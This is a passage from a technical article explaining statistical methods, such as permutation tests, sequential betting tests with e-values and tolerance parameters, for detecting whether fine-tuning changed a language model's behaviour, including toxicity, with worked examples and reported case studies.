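6. Shuffle the responses between the two groups, repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and calculate the p-value from the shuffled results.

For step 5 they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and has a fixed upper limit. With $M$ as the average of the two distributions and $D_{\text{KL}}$ as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution departs from another, it is

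$$\text{JSD}(P_0, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,M)$$

The shuffle has to move whole responses, because each response contributes to many similarities and those similarities are correlated.

The null hypothesis is that both checkpoints have the same distribution of responses to the prompt, but the test can only detect differences that affect the similarities, which depend on the embedding model. If that model places a refusal to discuss a poison close to an explanation of the poison because both are about the same subject, the test could miss a serious change.

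Rauba and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. In one case study, they asked nine models a medical question with and without an assigned role. They expected a medical role, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and a role such as comedian or child to change them:

| Models | Significant changes, medical roles | Significant changes, other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
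| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

They conclude that smaller models are less robust. The results suggest this, but Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, with no significant changes for medical roles and three out of four for the others. They also ran 72 tests, apparently without a correction for multiple testing, so chance alone would produce about four significant results.

In another case study, they compared several models' answers with GPT-4's and found a significant difference for only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. Their summary that most models "align" with GPT-4 overstates this result, since a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few responses to detect a difference.

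### Why repeated checks inflate false positives

Suppose an evaluator tests after every batch of prompts, using all the data so far, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Each check gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. For a normally distributed statistic and batches of equal size, the false-positive rates are:

| Number of checks | Probability of at least one false positive |
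|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The rate rises more slowly than for independent tests because successive checks share data. It still approaches 100% if the evaluator never stops checking.

Richter and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing three unchanged models with themselves. They ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of scores, after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000 prompts. It gave a false positive in 4 of 72 runs, compared with 1 of 72 for their own sequential test. This difference is too small to demonstrate the inflation, which should have been much larger with 160 checks. A likely reason is that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ignores the fact that both sets of responses came from the same prompts, which makes it conservative.

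### Testing by betting

The sequential test in Richter and colleagues' paper treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the model has changed. It compares a baseline model with a current one on a single behaviour score:

1. Start with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$.
2. Give the next prompt to both models. Let $b$ be the score of the baseline model's response and $b'$ the score of the current model's.
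3. Compute the betting score, $S_t = 1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$.
4. Multiply the wealth by it, so that $W_t = W_{t-1} \times S_t$.
5. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 0.05 level, reject the null hypothesis and stop.
6. Otherwise, retrain $\phi$ on all the scores so far and return to step 2.

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that turns a behaviour score into a number between −½ and ½. These limits keep the betting score positive. With more data, the network learns to give high numbers to scores more typical of the baseline model, which improves the bets.

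The guarantee against false positives holds however well the network learns, as long as it places each bet before seeing the result. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the average betting score is 1 and the gambler cannot expect to gain. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time.

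The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Unlike with p-values, larger e-values are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

In an invented example, the score is simply whether a response is harmful, and $\phi$ is fixed at 0.2 for harmless responses and −0.2 for harmful ones. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when a prompt gets worse and by 0.6 when one gets better, and otherwise stays the same. If nothing has changed, both are equally likely and the average factor is 1. Suppose that in fact 12% of prompts get worse and 4% get better. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

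$$0.12 \times \log 1.4 + 0.04 \times \log 0.6 \approx 0.020$$

per prompt. Since log 20 is about 3.0, rejection typically takes around 150 prompts. After 19 prompts have got worse and 6 have got better, for example, the wealth is 1.4¹⁹ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 27.9.

Being able to stop at any time reduces power. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, here 0.036. McNemar's test on the same 25 changed prompts gives $z$ = 13/5 = 2.6 and $p$ = 0.009, but that p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of prompts beforehand.

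Related prompts also need care, because the result on one paraphrase can help predict the result on the next. The simplest solution is to place one bet per cluster of related prompts, using the cluster's average betting score.

### Detecting toxic checkpoints

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the responses. The researchers tested every checkpoint against its original model 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original model almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more distant ones.

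As mentioned in the first section, false positives stayed below 5% when they compared unchanged original models. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself 24 times. One checkpoint had false positives in 2 of its 24 runs (8%), and the others had none. Two false positives in 240 runs are no reason to doubt the guarantee.

These experiments compare two fixed models, but a deployed model may change during monitoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, which aims to limit false alarms and detect a change soon after it happens. A gambler who has been losing small bets on an unchanged model has less wealth when the change comes. If that wealth has fallen to 0.1, it must grow 200-fold to reach 20. Restarting the test each week avoids this, but each new test has up to a 5% chance of a false positive,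 so the probability of at least one over a year of independent weekly tests could reach 93%.

### A tolerance for small changes

After fine-tuning, a test for any change in toxicity has the same weakness as a test for any change in text. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Dividing by $e^\epsilon$ slightly reduces the payoff of every bet. The null hypothesis is now that the distance between the two score distributions is at most $\epsilon$, where the distance is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. Under this null hypothesis, the average betting score is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$, which is never more than 1, so the guarantee still holds.

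They tested this on five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, such as translation and classification. All five had become more toxic on average. The strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings, including temperature. At the strictest tolerances, the test flagged every version in every run. Detection became rarer as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance, and at high tolerances the test flagged almost nothing. The most toxic version, which had been trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

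Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult because it has no natural unit. A bound of 5 percentage points on refusals is easy to interpret, but the meaning of a tolerance of 0.0038 depends on the network. As Richter and colleagues added data, some of their distance estimates were still rising when they had used the whole dataset.

A reference change can also make the tolerance very wide. In one comparison of translation ability, the tolerance was based on how much adding worked examples to the prompt changed the scores of Llama 3 70B. Aya 35B scored 0.123 on average and Llama scored 0.079, but none of ten runs detected a difference. Adding the examples had raised Llama's score to 0.121, so the tolerance covered the gap between the two models.

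The null hypothesis here is that the change is small, whereas an equivalence test has to reject the hypothesis that the change is large. The tolerance is therefore not an equivalence bound, and if the wealth never reaches 20, the evaluator has not shown that the change is within the tolerance.

The wealth may not grow even when a change exceeds the tolerance. In the example with harmful responses, the average gain is 0.4 × (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.032 per prompt, which is the distance if the network may not bet more than 0.2 in either direction. This distance exceeds a tolerance of 0.025, but the logarithm of the wealth now changes by 0.020 − 0.025 = −0.005 per prompt, so the wealth shrinks. The false-positive guarantee still holds, but the test is likely to miss changes only slightly larger than the tolerance.

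### Combining evidence on several measures

Suppose an evaluator has an e-value for each of four measures and wants to test the joint null hypothesis that fine-tuning changed none of them. The average of the four e-values is also a valid e-value, however the measures are correlated. Its expected value is the average of the four expected values, so it is at most 1 if nothing changed.

Multiplying e-values can be much more powerful than averaging them, but it is not always valid. Four e-values of 2.2 have an average of 2.2 but a product of 23.4, which passes the threshold of 20. Suppose that, when nothing has changed, each e-value is 2.2 with probability 1/2.2, or about 45%, and zero otherwise, so its expected value is 1. If the four are independent, they all equal 2.2 with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4%, so the false-positive rate stays below 5%. If they are four copies of the same measure,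 the product passes the threshold 45% of the time.

For a given pair of checkpoints, measures with separate, unrelated prompt sets give independent e-values, so the evaluator can multiply them. Measures that score the same responses usually give dependent e-values, but the evaluator can still average their betting scores within each prompt and multiply these averages across prompts. The product is valid if the prompts are independent, because the average for each new prompt then has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened on earlier prompts.

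This method also combines evidence from changes spread over several measures. Suppose 12% of prompts get worse and 4% get better on each of four measures, and the changes are independent of one another. With the same bets as before, the combined wealth reaches 20 after about 105 prompts, compared with 150 for one measure alone.

The network could also take all the scores for a response at once, as Richter and colleagues describe. It could then learn to bet on combinations, such as when two measures that usually move together move apart. Their method allows one tolerance for the whole set. For separate tolerances, they suggest parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for each of four measures from 20 to 80. For testing only the joint null hypothesis, averaging the four e-values is at least as powerful as the Bonferroni correction, because the average reaches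 20 whenever one of them reaches 80.

### What a rejection reveals

The tests differ in what has to change before they reject, and therefore in what the evaluator learns:

| Test | What a rejection indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities or border inputs | Next-token probabilities changed | Whether the weights changed or only the software, and whether behaviour changed noticeably |
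| Hamming MMD | The wording of responses changed | Whether their meaning changed |
| Similarity of meanings | Responses to a prompt changed in meaning | Whether the change matters for safety |
| Betting on a behaviour score | The distribution of that score changed, beyond any tolerance | The direction and size of the change |
| Joint test of named measures | The average of at least one measure changed | Which measure changed, and any behaviour outside the set |

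For a developer who has fine-tuned a model, a joint test of named measures is usually the most informative, because its null hypothesis might be true and concerns behaviours that matter. It also leads directly to estimates for each measure. A test of whole distributions can also help when the average hides a change. In the earlier example of a judge's scores from 1 to 5, the average stayed at 3 while the share of the most harmful responses rose from 20% to 30%. A betting test could detect that change because its network can learn to bet on the extreme scores.

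An outside user can use a cheap test of the output as an alarm, running it every hour and starting a fuller evaluation when it detects a change. If the cause is unknown, Pope and colleagues' method for describing differences in words can suggest which behaviours to measure. The evaluator should then draw new responses for the joint test, because a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough tends to stop on data that exaggerate the change.
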